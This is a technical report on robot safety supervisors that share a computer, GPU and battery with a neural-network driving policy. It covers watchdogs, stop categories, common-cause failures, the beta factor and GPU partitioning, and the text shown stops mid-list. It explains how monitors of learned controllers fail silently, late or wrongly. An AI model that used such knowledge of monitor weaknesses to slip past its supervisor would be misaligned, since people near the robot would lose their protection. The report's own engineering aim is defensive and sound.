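# Shared hardware between a robot's safety supervisor and its policy

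## The supervisor, the policy and the ways a robot is stopped

A robot that learns its movements from data usually runs two programs, a policy and a safety supervisor. The policy, today typically a neural network, takes in camera images and joint positions and chooses the next movement. The supervisor monitors the robot or its policy and can limit, override or stop the motion. Engineers add a supervisor because they cannot prove that a large neural network will behave well in every situation. The supervisor can be much simpler and may only check whether a person is within the robot's braking distance.

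This arrangement protects people only if the supervisor still works when the policy fails. If both run on one computer, a single event, such as an overheated processor or a dip in battery voltage, can disrupt both at once. The robot's response then depends on how it is stopped, and above all on what the motors do when they receive nothing from the supervisor.

### From camera to motor

A hypothetical mobile manipulator, a robot arm on a wheeled base, carries goods at 1.5 m/s through warehouse aisles where people also work. One computer module runs both the policy and the supervisor, and one battery powers the module, the sensors and the motors. These figures are ordinary. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) analyses a similar machine for Amazon Robotics. It travels at 1.5 to 2.0 m/s, has an onboard GPU and a forward camera that delivers 30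 images a second, and shares its floor with people around the clock. The single module is realistic too. In 2026 NVIDIA launched its Halos for Robotics system, promising AI computing and safety on one platform for mobile robots and humanoids, among others.

The camera takes an image and sends it to the module over the robot's internal network. The module's operating system copies the image into memory and schedules the policy and the supervisor on the processor. Both programs pass the image to the GPU, where the policy's neural network computes how the wheels and the arm should move and the supervisor's own neural network detects people. The results travel back over the internal network to the drives, the power electronics that feed current to the motors. A clock on the module stamps each image with its time of capture, wakes each program on schedule and measures how long each step takes,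 and the battery powers all of this hardware.

The policy and the supervisor share the GPU, the processor with its operating system, the clock, the network and the power supply. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, describes a safety function as a sensor, some logic and a device that acts on the machine. The path from the sensor to that device is a safety channel. On the warehouse robot, hardly any part of that channel serves the supervisor alone.

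At this speed, the robot travels 5 cm between two images and 15 cm during a delay of a tenth of a second.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power. A category 0 stop, termed "uncontrolled" in the standard, removes the power at once. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while they brake the machine under control, then removes the power once the machine is still. A category 2 stop brakes the same way but leaves the power on afterwards so that the motors can hold their position.

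Modern drives carry out category 0 with a function called safe torque off (STO), which prevents the motor from producing torque. STO does not brake anything. As Werner and colleagues point out, a motor that loses its torque while running simply coasts, and where gravity pulls on a load the machine may need a mechanical brake as well. On the warehouse robot a bare category 0 stop would let the base roll on and the arm sink, unless brakes engage on the wheels and joints. The aim is a safe state, a condition in which the robot no longer threatens people, and for this robot that means standing still with the brakes applied. (Some robots, such as those on legs, have no such easy safe state.)

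Sources disagree on how far a category 2 stop can be used for safety. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor maker, rules it out for any shutdown in the event of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. Werner and colleagues are more permissive, describing a machine tool on which opening the guard triggers a category 2 stop because cutting the power would lose the exact position of the workpiece. A separate safety function monitors the standstill and triggers STO if the motor moves. The difference lies in this monitoring, which is needed because a motor that still has power can start again.

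A category 1 stop is gentler on the load than coasting and usually shorter, so it seems the natural choice for the warehouse robot. However, it relies on something to do the braking, which is a serious weakness when hardware is shared. In the simplest version, the drive starts to brake and a timer triggers STO after a fixed delay. Nothing checks the braking during that delay, so the motor may run on unbraked until the timer expires, and Werner and colleagues warn that in the worst case it may even accelerate. The section *Protective stop and emergency stop* in ABB's manual for its IRC5 robot controller describes a default category 1 stop that removes power after about one second. With that delay and no braking, the warehouse robot would travel 1.5 m at full speed before it began to coast.

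A better version monitors the deceleration and triggers STO as soon as the speed departs from the planned ramp. The drive should calculate the ramp, because if the computer module does, a crash of the module turns the category 1 stop into a delayed category 0 stop.

### The Simplex pattern

Stopping the robot is the crudest thing a supervisor can do. Control engineers first proposed a more general arrangement, the Simplex architecture, for trying out new and complex controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. An untrusted controller, here the neural network, normally drives the machine. A fallback controller is simple enough to trust and can bring the machine to a safe state, though with poorer performance. A monitor decides which of the two has control. In this report's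 terms, the untrusted controller is the policy, and the monitor and fallback controller together make up the supervisor.

The switching rule is the difficult part, because the monitor has to act while the fallback controller can still recover the system. Nesti and colleagues built such a rule for a pendulum that a motor keeps balanced upright. They described its state x by two angles and two angular speeds, and computed a matrix P such that the fallback controller can recover the pendulum from any state where xᵀPx is below 1. The monitor hands control to the fallback controller when this value reaches 1, and returns it to the neural network only when the value has fallen below 0.1. Without that gap, control might switch back and forth many times a second. Strictly, the monitor should test the predicted next state, since one bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery between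 two checks. The researchers left out the prediction because they lacked the computing time, and relied on their limit being cautious.

Their second machine was a wheeled rover, much more like the warehouse robot. Its monitor used distances from a laser scanner. As an obstacle came nearer, the safe side capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, and then stopped the rover until a human operator acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop came within one 100 ms cycle. In another run, they doubled the neural network's speed commands through a remote channel, as an attacker might. The safe side trimmed the commands near the walls, and the rover still finished its course.

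Both demonstrations ran the policy and supervisor on one chip, separated by a software layer. Linux, the general-purpose operating system on the policy's side, does not guarantee response times, so the pendulum's monitor checked whether the neural network's output was fresh as well as judging the state. Over 10,000 measurements, a round trip from the safe side to the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, and the control cycle lasted 4 ms. The slowest response arrived about 24 microseconds before its deadline. The network was also tiny, with a single hidden layer, and ran on the ordinary processor, so these timings are weak evidence of how a large policy on a GPU would perform.

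The freshness check lets the trusted side monitor the untrusted side, but not the reverse. On both machines the trusted side also sends the motor commands, so if it freezes, something downstream has to detect the failure.

### Stop-on-command and run-on-permission

There are two ways to connect a supervisor to a motor. In a stop-on-command design, the robot moves as the policy directs until the supervisor sends a stop message. In a run-on-permission design, the robot moves only while the supervisor keeps sending permission. The two behave alike while everything works, but if the supervisor fails and stops sending messages, a stop-on-command robot keeps moving while a run-on-permission robot stops.

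Suppose the warehouse robot's computer module hangs while the base is moving, and the drives keep carrying out the last speed command they received. In a stop-on-command design, the supervisor hangs with the module and cannot send the stop command, so the robot continues at 1.5 m/s until it hits something or a person presses a separate emergency button. In a run-on-permission design, the hang cuts off the permission signal, and the robot stops without the supervisor having to detect the fault.

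A lost message has the same effect as a dead sender. In one scenario in Negri's analysis, radio interference at 2.4 GHz blocks an emergency stop command, but the watchdog, a timer meant to catch failures, does not trigger. The robot cannot tell that it missed the command. A watchdog that counts ordinary traffic could well behave like this, since losing one message leaves the rest of the stream intact. Negri's proposed framework has the robot acknowledge every safety command within 10 ms, with up to three retransmissions if it does not, so that every command arrives within 50 ms. These figures are goals. The scheme addresses a bad link but not a dead sender, because a crashed supervisor will not retransmit.

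Machine builders adopted the permission principle long before robots used neural networks. *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, treats de-energization, or stopping a machine by removing its energy, as a fundamental safety principle. Combined with the quiescent current principle, under which a current flows as long as all is well, it makes the machine stop by itself in most cases, even when the power fails. Drives already have a suitable input. According to SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions*, an external safety controller triggers STO by disconnecting the drive's STO input. A broken wire or a loss of power to the controller therefore stops the motor just as a deliberate stop would.

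The main limit on the principle, according to ZVEI, is that it must not apply where the loss of energy itself creates a hazard, as when a clamp opens and releases a tool. If the warehouse robot's gripper needs power to hold a crate, withdrawing permission should stop the wheels and the arm but leave the gripper closed. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues more generally in *Physical AI Safety* that interrupting a physical action midway can create risks of its own, so engineers should decide beforehand how the robot is to leave each action, and then test it by withdrawing authorization at random moments.

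Restarting needs as much care as stopping. If the supervisor's permission to move switches on and off and the robot follows each change, it will lurch forward whenever the supervisor briefly recovers. Negri lists this among his unsafe actions, with the example of a robot that resumes because its perception software's confidence has recovered, while a person still stands 0.8 m away. Under ZVEI's rule, a machine that has shut down after a dangerous failure must not restart automatically until someone has corrected the fault.

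The other drawback is false stops, since every brief fault in the supervisor or its network now halts the robot. ZVEI observes that unwanted downtime tempts people to tamper with safety equipment. That is a reason to make the permission signal reliable, but it hardly justifies going back to stop-on-command, where the same faults would still occur unnoticed.

### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A permission signal must also be something that only a running program can renew. Suppose the supervisor grants permission by switching an output pin to a high voltage. If the computer freezes, the pin may well stay high, and the drive keeps receiving permission after the program has stopped.

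The usual solution is a heartbeat and a watchdog. A heartbeat is a regular signal that one component sends to another to show that it is still working. A watchdog is a timer that resets or stops a system when an expected heartbeat does not arrive. On the warehouse robot, they could work as follows.

1. The supervisor receives an image, looks for people and finds the path clear.
2. It sends a heartbeat to a watchdog outside the computer module. With 30 images a second, that makes one heartbeat every 33 ms.
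3. The watchdog restarts its countdown from 100 ms and keeps the drives' permission switched on.
4. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog withdraws the permission, the drives brake, and STO follows.
5. The permission stays off until a person has checked the robot and released it.

Many watchdogs only reset the computer, which is not enough here because the module may need many seconds to restart and the motors must not move in the meantime. The watchdog also needs its own oscillator so that it keeps counting if the module's clock stops.

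The timeout is a compromise. At 100 ms the watchdog tolerates two lost heartbeats in a row. At 40 ms it would react 9 cm sooner, but a single lost heartbeat would halt the robot. To see what the choice costs, suppose a person steps into the aisle just after the camera has taken its last useful image. The distance d that the robot still travels is

d = v · (t_image + t_watchdog + t_drive) + v² / (2a)

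where v is the speed, t_image the age of the image when its heartbeat reaches the watchdog, t_watchdog the timeout, t_drive the reaction time of the drives, and a the deceleration. With 50 ms, 100 ms and 20 ms for the three times and a deceleration of 2 m/s², all of them assumptions for this example, the robot rolls about 26 cm before it begins to brake and 56 cm while braking, or 82 cm in total. The supervisor has to forbid motion at a greater distance than that, or its permission was never safe to give.

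The simple watchdog described so far checks only that a heartbeat came in time. A program stuck in a loop that contains the heartbeat instruction will pass this check, even if it sends thousands of heartbeats a second. A windowed watchdog also rejects heartbeats that come too early. If each heartbeat must come 20 to 100 ms after the last, a loop that fast trips the watchdog at once.

A windowed watchdog still does not catch a very common programming mistake. Many programs send their heartbeat from a small separate task that a timer starts every 33 ms and that has no connection with the search for people. If the GPU hangs and the search stops, the task keeps sending heartbeats on time and the watchdog does not trip. The heartbeat then shows only that the operating system can still start a task, so the designer cannot use it to confirm that the search is running.

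A stricter kind, the question-and-answer watchdog, sends the supervisor a different number each time, and the supervisor must return the correct result of a calculation within the window. A careful designer spreads the calculation over the stages of the check, so that receiving the image, running the neural network and comparing the distances each contribute a part. If the program skips a stage, the answer is wrong. This catches the timer mistake as well as many faults in the processor and in the order of the program's steps.

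The answer still depends only on whether the stages ran. If the camera driver keeps delivering the same frozen image, every stage will run and every answer will be right. A GPU that returns garbage will also pass if the calculation records only that the GPU returned something. The designer can catch some of these faults by rejecting repeated images, or by occasionally sending a test image with a known result through the GPU and making that result part of the answer. But no question of this kind can establish that the neural network recognises the person actually in the aisle.

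Robot software has begun to include heartbeats at much higher levels, where they guarantee even less. In *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a program called WatchdogSupervisor starts each task, monitors its heartbeats while it runs and records the result. This helps detect stalled tasks, but a software watchdog depends on the operating system beneath it, and if it runs on the same computer as the program it monitors, one crash can stop both.

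### Silent, late and wrong

Supervisors fail in three ways that call for different remedies. They can be silent and produce no output, late and produce the right output after it was needed, or wrong and produce a timely output that does not match the actual situation. The table shows what the warehouse robot does in each case when a person steps into its path.

| The supervisor is | Stop-on-command | Run-on-permission |
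|---|---|---|
| Silent | The robot drives on | The robot stops when the watchdog's timeout expires |
| Late | The robot stops too late | The robot stops in time only if the watchdog can detect the delay |
| Wrong (it finds the path clear) | The robot drives on | The robot drives on |

Under run-on-permission, the robot runs only while it keeps receiving the supervisor's heartbeat, so it stops if the supervisor goes silent. This protection against silence is complete as long as the heartbeat really depends on the supervisor's work and the watchdog and the switch behind it do not fail along with the module.

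Lateness is harder for a watchdog to catch, because it comes in two kinds. If the supervisor stalls, its next heartbeat comes late, and the watchdog treats a long enough stall as silence. But a delay can also build up while the heartbeats stay on time, for example when images wait in a queue before the GPU processes them. The supervisor still completes 30 checks a second and sends 30 heartbeats, but each check uses an old image. Such a delay might grow as large as in one of Negri's scenarios, where 50 robots operate in a zone designed for 20 and the latency rises from 22 to 180 ms although no single component has failed. At 1.5 m/s, the extra 158 ms add 24 cm to the stopping distance. If the warehouse robot's supervisor fell behind in this way while still sending heartbeats on time, none of the watchdogs described above would react.

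The remedy is to attach to every permission the capture time of the image it was based on, and to have the watchdog reject any permission whose image is too old. This works if the camera's and the watchdog's timestamps agree, so it matters which clock each one uses.

Run-on-permission gives no protection when the supervisor is wrong. The permission still arrives on time, at the right intervals and based on a fresh image, but it is mistaken. Negri's scenarios include workers wearing yellow vests that were not in the perception network's training data, and a change in the warehouse lighting that lowers the network's accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months without setting off any alarm. Liu and colleagues open their paper with a milder case, in which a gripper closes on empty air while every layer of the software reports success.

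Shared hardware can produce all three failures. A power cut makes the supervisor silent, and an overloaded GPU makes it late. A corrupted memory cell or a false timestamp can make it wrong, and may cause the policy to err in the same direction at the same moment. A permission signal and a good watchdog are an inexpensive, well-tried way to handle a silent supervisor. Detecting a wrong one requires a second check through a channel that the same fault does not reach.

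## Independence, common causes and cascading failures

Engineers usually justify a supervisor by multiplying the probability that the policy fails dangerously by the probability that the supervisor is out of action. Both are small, so the two failures should almost never coincide. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and hardware shared by both programs is a good reason to doubt that they are.

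### The probability that both fail

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The policy rarely fails dangerously.
2. The supervisor is rarely unavailable.
3. Therefore a dangerous policy failure will almost never meet an unavailable supervisor.

An example with illustrative numbers shows its appeal. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy does something dangerous, such as driving at a person, once in ten hours, so its rate of dangerous failures λ is 0.1 per hour. Suppose also that the supervisor is unavailable for a fraction u = 0.0001 of the time, or about 53 minutes in a year of continuous operation. Multiplying λ by u gives 0.00001 unprotected failures per hour, so one robot would run for more than eleven years, on average, between unprotected failures.

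The premises do not support that figure. The second one gives the supervisor's average over the whole year, and for nearly all of that year the policy was working. What counts is the supervisor's state in the few moments when the policy has failed. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give the general rule, which for this robot becomes

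P(both failed) = P(policy failed) × P(supervisor down | policy failed)

where the vertical bar means "given that". An engineer may replace the last term with the supervisor's ordinary unavailability only if the two failures are statistically independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability of the other.

So the argument needs a further premise about how often the two fail together. Let q be the share of dangerous policy failures that also disable the supervisor, whether they leave it silent, late or wrong. In the remaining cases the supervisor is down only by coincidence, with probability u. For a stop-on-command robot, on which any outage of the supervisor leaves the policy in charge, this gives

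unprotected failures per hour = λ[q + (1 − q)u]

The table keeps λ and u as before and varies only q.

| q | Unprotected failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 100,000 hours |
| 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 50,000 hours |
| 0.001 | 0.00011 | 9,100 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.00101 | 990 hours |
| 0.1 | 0.01001 | 100 hours |

If one policy failure in a hundred also disables the supervisor, the rate rises about a hundredfold, to 0.001 per hour. A robot that runs around the clock would have an unprotected failure about every six weeks. Making the supervisor more reliable by cutting u to a tenth would lower the rate by less than 1 per cent, whereas halving q would almost halve it.

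The supervisor's uptime record would not reveal joint failures, in which the supervisor and the policy fail together. Suppose these occur 0.001 times per hour and each disables the supervisor for ten seconds. They would add about 0.000003 to an unavailability of 0.0001, which is too little for anyone to notice, even though the robot most needed its supervisor during those seconds.

In a run-on-permission design, the robot stops when the supervisor stops signalling, so q needs to include only joint failures that make the supervisor's output wrong, or late in a way the watchdog doesn't detect. If nine in ten joint failures just stop the signal, q falls from 0.01 to 0.001. This is a large reduction for a simple measure, but q is still ten times u.

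### Common-cause and cascading failures

Most of the vocabulary for such failures comes from two standards. IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), covers electronic safety systems in general. ISO 26262, whose terms appear in *Road vehicles* (2018), adapts IEC 61508 for cars. ISO 26262 does not apply to a warehouse robot, but its definitions are more precise than those in IEC 61508.

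ISO defines dependent failures as failures that are not statistically independent, meaning that P_AB ≠ P_A × P_B, where P_AB is the probability that failures A and B both occur. They need not be simultaneous, as long as they occur close enough together to have the same effect as simultaneous failures. The term covers common-cause failures and cascading failures.

IEC 61508, as quoted by Rausand and Lundteigen, defines a common-cause failure as one that involves "concurrent failures of two or more separate channels in a multiple channel system" and causes the system to fail. Read strictly, this excludes a joint failure of a policy and its supervisor, because a channel in IEC 61508 carries out a safety function and the policy does not. ISO's wider definition fits the robot better. It covers failures of two or more elements "resulting directly from a single specific event or root cause", and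 an element can be almost any piece of hardware or software.

In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. ISO 26262 defines freedom from interference as the "absence of cascading failures between two or ..." that could violate a safety requirement, as quoted in TASKING's *Freedom from Interference* (2021). Independence is a stronger property because it requires the absence of both cascading and common-cause failures that would violate a safety goal, according to exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*.

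Three events on the warehouse robot show the difference.

| Event | Kind of failure | Does freedom from interference exclude it? | Does independence exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy misjudges a gap while a loose wire happens to have cut the supervisor's stop output | Two independent failures | No | No |
| The module overheats and both programs crash | Common cause | No | Yes |
| The policy's program leaks memory until the operating system kills the supervisor to free some | Cascading | Yes | Yes |

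The second row matters when a supplier advertises freedom from interference. The claim may be true of two programs on one chip, but the chip can still overheat. Even full independence does not rule out the coincidence in the first row, which is the λu of the original argument.

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause of failure into a root cause, such as heat, and a coupling factor, the common property that exposes both items to the root cause. Engineers can address either one. Better cooling makes overheating rarer and also prevents failures that would have affected only one program. Moving the supervisor to another computer removes the coupling factor. On the warehouse robot, all five resources that the two programs share are coupling factors.

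The two kinds of dependent failure are less distinct than the table suggests. If a dip in battery voltage resets two computers, an engineer who lists the battery as an element will record a cascading failure, while one who lists only the computers will record a common cause. ISO acknowledges that the classification may depend on the hierarchy of the elements. The 2011 edition of its vocabulary stated that cascading failures are not common-cause failures, but the 2018 edition allows a cascading failure to be the root cause of one. The classification makes little difference to the robot's safety as long as the analysis includes the event.

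Freedom from interference has a more troublesome gap, because its definition depends on the word "failure". In the 2011 edition, an element fails when it can no longer perform a function as required. In *A question about ISO26262*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Haworth (2017) suspected that the definition of freedom from interference might not be exactly what its writers intended. Drew (2017) replied in the same thread with the example of a component that floods another with messages while still doing its own job. He wrote that anyone who insists this component has not technically failed has "bigger problems" than the wording of the standard.

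Drew is right about the engineering, but the wording matters on a shared computer, where this case is likely to be common. The policy might compute a correct movement but delay the supervisor's check by a tenth of a second while doing so. Read literally, no failure has cascaded, because the policy has not failed, but the supervisor is still late. A crowded aisle could make this worse by giving the policy more work and also making it more likely to err, which raises q. The practical remedy is to make the supervisor's deadline a safety requirement, for example that every check must finish within 33 ms, and to treat any program that makes it miss the deadline as interfering.

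### The beta factor

IEC 61508 offers the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, for quantifying dependent failures. In this model, a fraction β of a channel's failures have a common cause and affect all channels at once. The channel's failure rate λ is therefore the sum of an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ.

Its effect is easiest to see with two identical channels, either of which can stop the machine. Let λ_U be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test, and τ the time between tests. Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that neither channel works when the machine needs it as

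PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λ_U τ]² / 3 + βλ_U τ / 2

The first term is the chance that both channels have failed separately, and the second that they have failed together. With an assumed λ_U of one failure in a million hours and a test once a year, the result is about 0.000026 for β = 0. With β = 2 per cent it is 0.00011, more than four times as high, and the common cause accounts for nearly four fifths of it. (The second term stays the same in their formula for three channels that vote.)

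β is not a substitute for q in the earlier formula, although both are conditional probabilities. β is a fraction of hardware failures, whereas q is a fraction of all the policy's dangerous failures, most of which are probably errors of judgement on hardware that works. A β of 0.01 therefore does not imply a q of 0.01.

Second, the model assumes that the channels fail at the same rate. For unequal channels, Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround that uses the geometric mean of the rates, but they warn that it can give unrealistic results unless the rates are of the same order of magnitude. For example, if the policy fails 0.1 times an hour and the supervisor 0.00001 times, the geometric mean is 0.001 per hour. A β of 2 per cent then predicts 0.00002 joint failures per hour, which is twice the supervisor's total failure rate.

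There is also little evidence for the values of β. Most users of IEC 61508 will take them from a checklist of 37 questions in Part 6 of the standard. Each yes earns points, and a table converts the total into a β of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the logic, or 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and actuators. In a draft of Part 6, the IEC (1997) stated that it knew of no data on common-cause failures to calibrate the method with, so the tables reflected "engineering judgement". In that draft, putting the channels on separate circuit boards earns 4 points, and testing the system against heat, vibration and electrical interference earns 20.

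Because the table assigns β in steps, adding points does not always lower it. With the draft's thresholds, the 4 points for separate boards lower β from 5 to 2 per cent if they raise the total from 44 to 48, but change nothing if they raise it from 50 to 54. Rausand and Lundteigen report similar criticism, along with complaints that many questions are ambiguous and the scores unexplained. They also describe an older checklist by Humphreys, from 1987, whose values run from about 0.1 to 30 per cent. The two methods' highest values differ sixfold, so they are useful for comparing designs but not for measuring β.

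Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat work on improving the checklist in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*. The IEC (2025) keeps beta-factor methods in its draft of the next edition, where they still apply to hardware-related causes. If two channels run identical programs on identical data, though, a software bug that crashes one will normally crash the other, so β for that bug is close to 100 per cent. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, notes that it is still under discussion how to demonstrate that computer-based safety systems in power plants are free of common-cause failures.

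AI computers are even further from what the checklist covers. The questions in the 1997 draft are about cables, cabinets, maintenance and staff training. They do not cover a shared operating system, a queue of work on a GPU or the images used to train a neural network. For the warehouse robot, which runs both programs on one module, the answer to nearly every question about separation would be no, yet the table would still give a β of no more than 5 per cent. A designer learns very little about q from such a figure for this kind of module.

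### Separate boards on one battery

Suppose the engineers now move the supervisor to a separate board with its own processor, memory and clock, while the policy stays on the GPU module. One battery still powers both boards and the motors.

The two boards remain dependent because they share a battery. ISO gives a similar example, in which an overvoltage on a shared 3.3-volt supply damages two microcontrollers. On the robot, if the policy wrongly commands full acceleration, the motors draw a heavy current, the battery voltage dips and the supervisor's board may reset just when the robot needs it. Because this failure cascades from the policy to the supervisor, separating the boards has not secured even freedom from interference.

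The harm from a voltage dip depends on how the supervisor controls the motors. If the dip resets the supervisor but leaves the drives running, a robot that stops only when the supervisor sends a command will keep accelerating, whereas a robot that needs the supervisor's continuous permission to run will stop. If the battery dies, the drives also lose power, and brakes that engage without power can hold the robot.

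Whether the boards count as independent then depends on the definition. Under exida's definition, only dependent failures that violate a safety goal matter, so the boards could count as independent if every electrical fault leaves the robot at a standstill. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* is stricter about layers of protection against a hazardous event, and counts a layer as independent only if it demonstrably has no potential for common-cause failures with the other layers. The boards fail this test because they share a battery, whatever the robot does after a fault.

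The lenient definition suits the warehouse robot better, since a second battery adds little if losing the first one already stops the machine. But it relies entirely on the claim that every fault ends safely, and an overvoltage that left the permission output stuck on would disprove that claim. The claim also holds only if the robot has a safe state that it can maintain without power. IEC 61508 notes that some equipment is safe only while something continuously controls it, and the same battery fault could make a legged robot fall mid-step.

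### Separate computers with the same neural network

In the second case, the engineers remove every shared part by giving the supervisor its own camera, GPU, clock, network and battery. But to save effort, they have it detect people with a copy of the policy's image-processing network.

A worker then crouches beside a pallet in a pose that never occurred in the training images. The policy's copy detects no person, and the robot drives on. The supervisor's copy receives almost the same image, also detects no person, and keeps granting permission. The robot hits the worker even though there was complete freedom from interference, since neither computer disturbed the other.

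This is a common-cause failure whose root cause is a gap in the training data and whose coupling factor is the copied network. Rausand and Lundteigen list the same software and the same design as coupling factors, along with the same location and the same environment. ISO has a narrower term, common mode failure, for elements that fail in the same manner. Its example is a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If the sensors drift together, the comparison does not detect the fault. Comparing the two copies of the network would also miss the failure here, because their outputs agree.

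Running copies of the same network in the policy and the supervisor can cause far more unprotected failures than sharing hardware does. Suppose one in twenty of the policy's dangerous failures occurs because its network misses a person, and the supervisor's copy misses the same person nine times out of ten. Then q is 0.045 and the robot has an unprotected failure about every 220 hours, even though the two computers share no parts. Run-on-permission does not prevent these failures, because the supervisor is still working and wrongly gives permission.

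Protection against a shared blind spot requires diversity, which IEC 61508 defines as "different means of performing a required function". A second network with a different design but the same training images gives only partial protection. It may well make different errors on familiar scenes, but neither network will have been trained on a pose that is missing from the images.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a check that works by a different method altogether. They also warn that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults in learned components, though for this they cite earlier work and do not measure it. In their design for self-driving cars, a neural network handles normal perception and a separate safety layer looks for obstacles by geometry, using distances from a laser scanner. The layer is certain to detect an obstacle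 at distance x if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings of the algorithm. With assumed values of 0.02 for k and 0.1 m for b, an obstacle 5 m away must be at least 20 cm high. A crouching worker easily exceeds that, and the check needs no training image of a crouching worker because it never tries to recognise people. It has blind spots of its own. The fork of a forklift truck, 5 cm above the floor, would fall below the line at every distance. But the neural network has no particular reason to miss the same objects, and that difference is what lowers q.

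ISO cautions that diversity does not guarantee independence. To make the car less cautious, Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the neural network's lane markings under certain conditions, which made the layer partly dependent on the network. They call two functions independent if neither feeds into the other, directly or through intermediate steps. By this definition, lane detection and obstacle detection are independent even when both take the same sensor data. The definition rules out cascading failures between them but not common-cause failures, since one faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

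Robot learning may be moving in the opposite direction. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys learned models that predict the consequences of a robot's actions. In some of these systems, one model both chooses and scores actions, or shares its parameters with the policy. The survey lists common-mode failure as the result of shared representations and data. A supervisor built on such a model would tend to approve the policy's mistakes because it would make the same wrong predictions.

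According to Rausand and Lundteigen, some industries avoid diversity because two different systems are more complex and make maintenance errors more likely. Diversity also doesn't make up for shared hardware, because a geometric check on the warehouse robot's single module would still hang whenever the module did. But a geometric check needs no neural network and therefore no GPU, so engineers can put it on its own small computer much more easily than they could a second copy of the policy's network.

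## Sharing a GPU

A geometric check cannot distinguish a person from a pallet. If the supervisor kept the warehouse robot as far from every object as from a person, the robot could hardly reach a shelf. Many designers therefore add a camera and a neural network that recognises people. The network may perform billions of multiplications per image, and at 30 images a second it has 33 ms to complete them. A GPU performs thousands of these multiplications at once, so it is well suited to running the network.

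Learned monitors, neural networks that check the policy rather than the aisle, also need a GPU. Such a monitor might estimate whether the current image resembles the policy's training data, or predict where a proposed movement will lead. It can be nearly as large as the policy.

The robot usually has a GPU already. NVIDIA sells its Jetson Thor module, a robot computer with a built-in GPU, to run policies that turn images and spoken instructions into movements. Putting the supervisor on the same GPU saves the cost, power and cooling of a second one.

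### Time slices, MPS and hardware partitions

An NVIDIA GPU consists of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are groups of compute cores. Thor has 20 of them. A program sends work to the GPU in pieces called kernels, and running a neural network takes a long sequence of kernels for every image. The GPU keeps state for each program, called a GPU context. This includes the program's memory allocations, queues of kernels and address space, which maps the addresses the program uses to places in physical memory.

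By default, each program has its own context and the GPU runs the contexts in turn. Bakita and Anderson (2025), in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, describe a case in which each context runs for 2 ms, or until it runs out of work, before the GPU switches to the next. A switch takes roughly 0.1 ms, according to Xing, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM*.

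These figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose the supervisor's network needs a GPU time w for each image, a slice lasts s, a switch takes c, and N other contexts always have work waiting. One check then takes up to about

T = (w / s) · (N + 1) · (s + c)

If w = 10 ms and only the policy competes with the supervisor for the GPU, T is 21 ms. If a speech model and a mapping program also keep the GPU busy, N is 3 and T rises to 42 ms, which is longer than the 33 ms between images. A supervisor that checks every image in order would then fall behind by about 0.2 s every second. After two seconds, the robot would be about 60 cm past the place where the camera took the image being checked. The supervisor can avoid this backlog by discarding all but the newest image, but each check still takes 42 ms.

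Time slicing isolates faults well because each program stays in its own context, but it wastes GPU capacity. Bakita and Anderson measured an image-detection network on a desktop GPU and found that it used only 40 per cent of the streaming multiprocessors (SMs) on average, while every other program had to wait.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) fills these gaps by letting kernels from different programs run at the same time. The programs connect as clients to an MPS server, which places their kernels in one shared context. The clients keep separate address spaces, so the policy cannot overwrite the supervisor's memory. They share much else, including a single time slice and a limit on how many kernels can run at once. If a mapping program runs outside MPS, the policy and the supervisor together get half of the GPU's time, instead of the two thirds they would get if all three programs had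 separate contexts.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into partitions. According to NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide*, each partition in a data-centre GPU has its own path through the memory system, including cache banks and memory controllers. In 2026 NVIDIA brought MIG to the Thor T5000 module as a "technology preview feature" of JetPack 7.2, its software package for robot computers. NVIDIA recommends giving one partition 12 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) and the other 8, and suggests using the smaller one for control, perception or safety-critical work. Reserving that partition for the supervisor takes 40 per cent of the SMs away from the policy, even when the supervisor is idle.

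### A fatal fault under MPS

Suppose the warehouse robot runs both programs under MPS, and the policy's software stores detected objects in a table with room for 64. In a crowded aisle, it detects a 65th object and writes past the end of the table, to an address that belongs to no allocation.

1. The GPU's memory management unit, which translates addresses, finds no physical memory for this one. It records the address and the queue that the kernel came from.
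2. NVIDIA's driver also finds no allocation there and reports a fatal fault to the firmware on the GPU.
3. The firmware shuts down all the compute queues in the shared context, the supervisor's included.
4. The MPS server tells both programs that a fatal fault has occurred, but not which of them caused it.
5. The server's status changes from ACTIVE to FAULT. It now refuses new clients until every affected client has exited.
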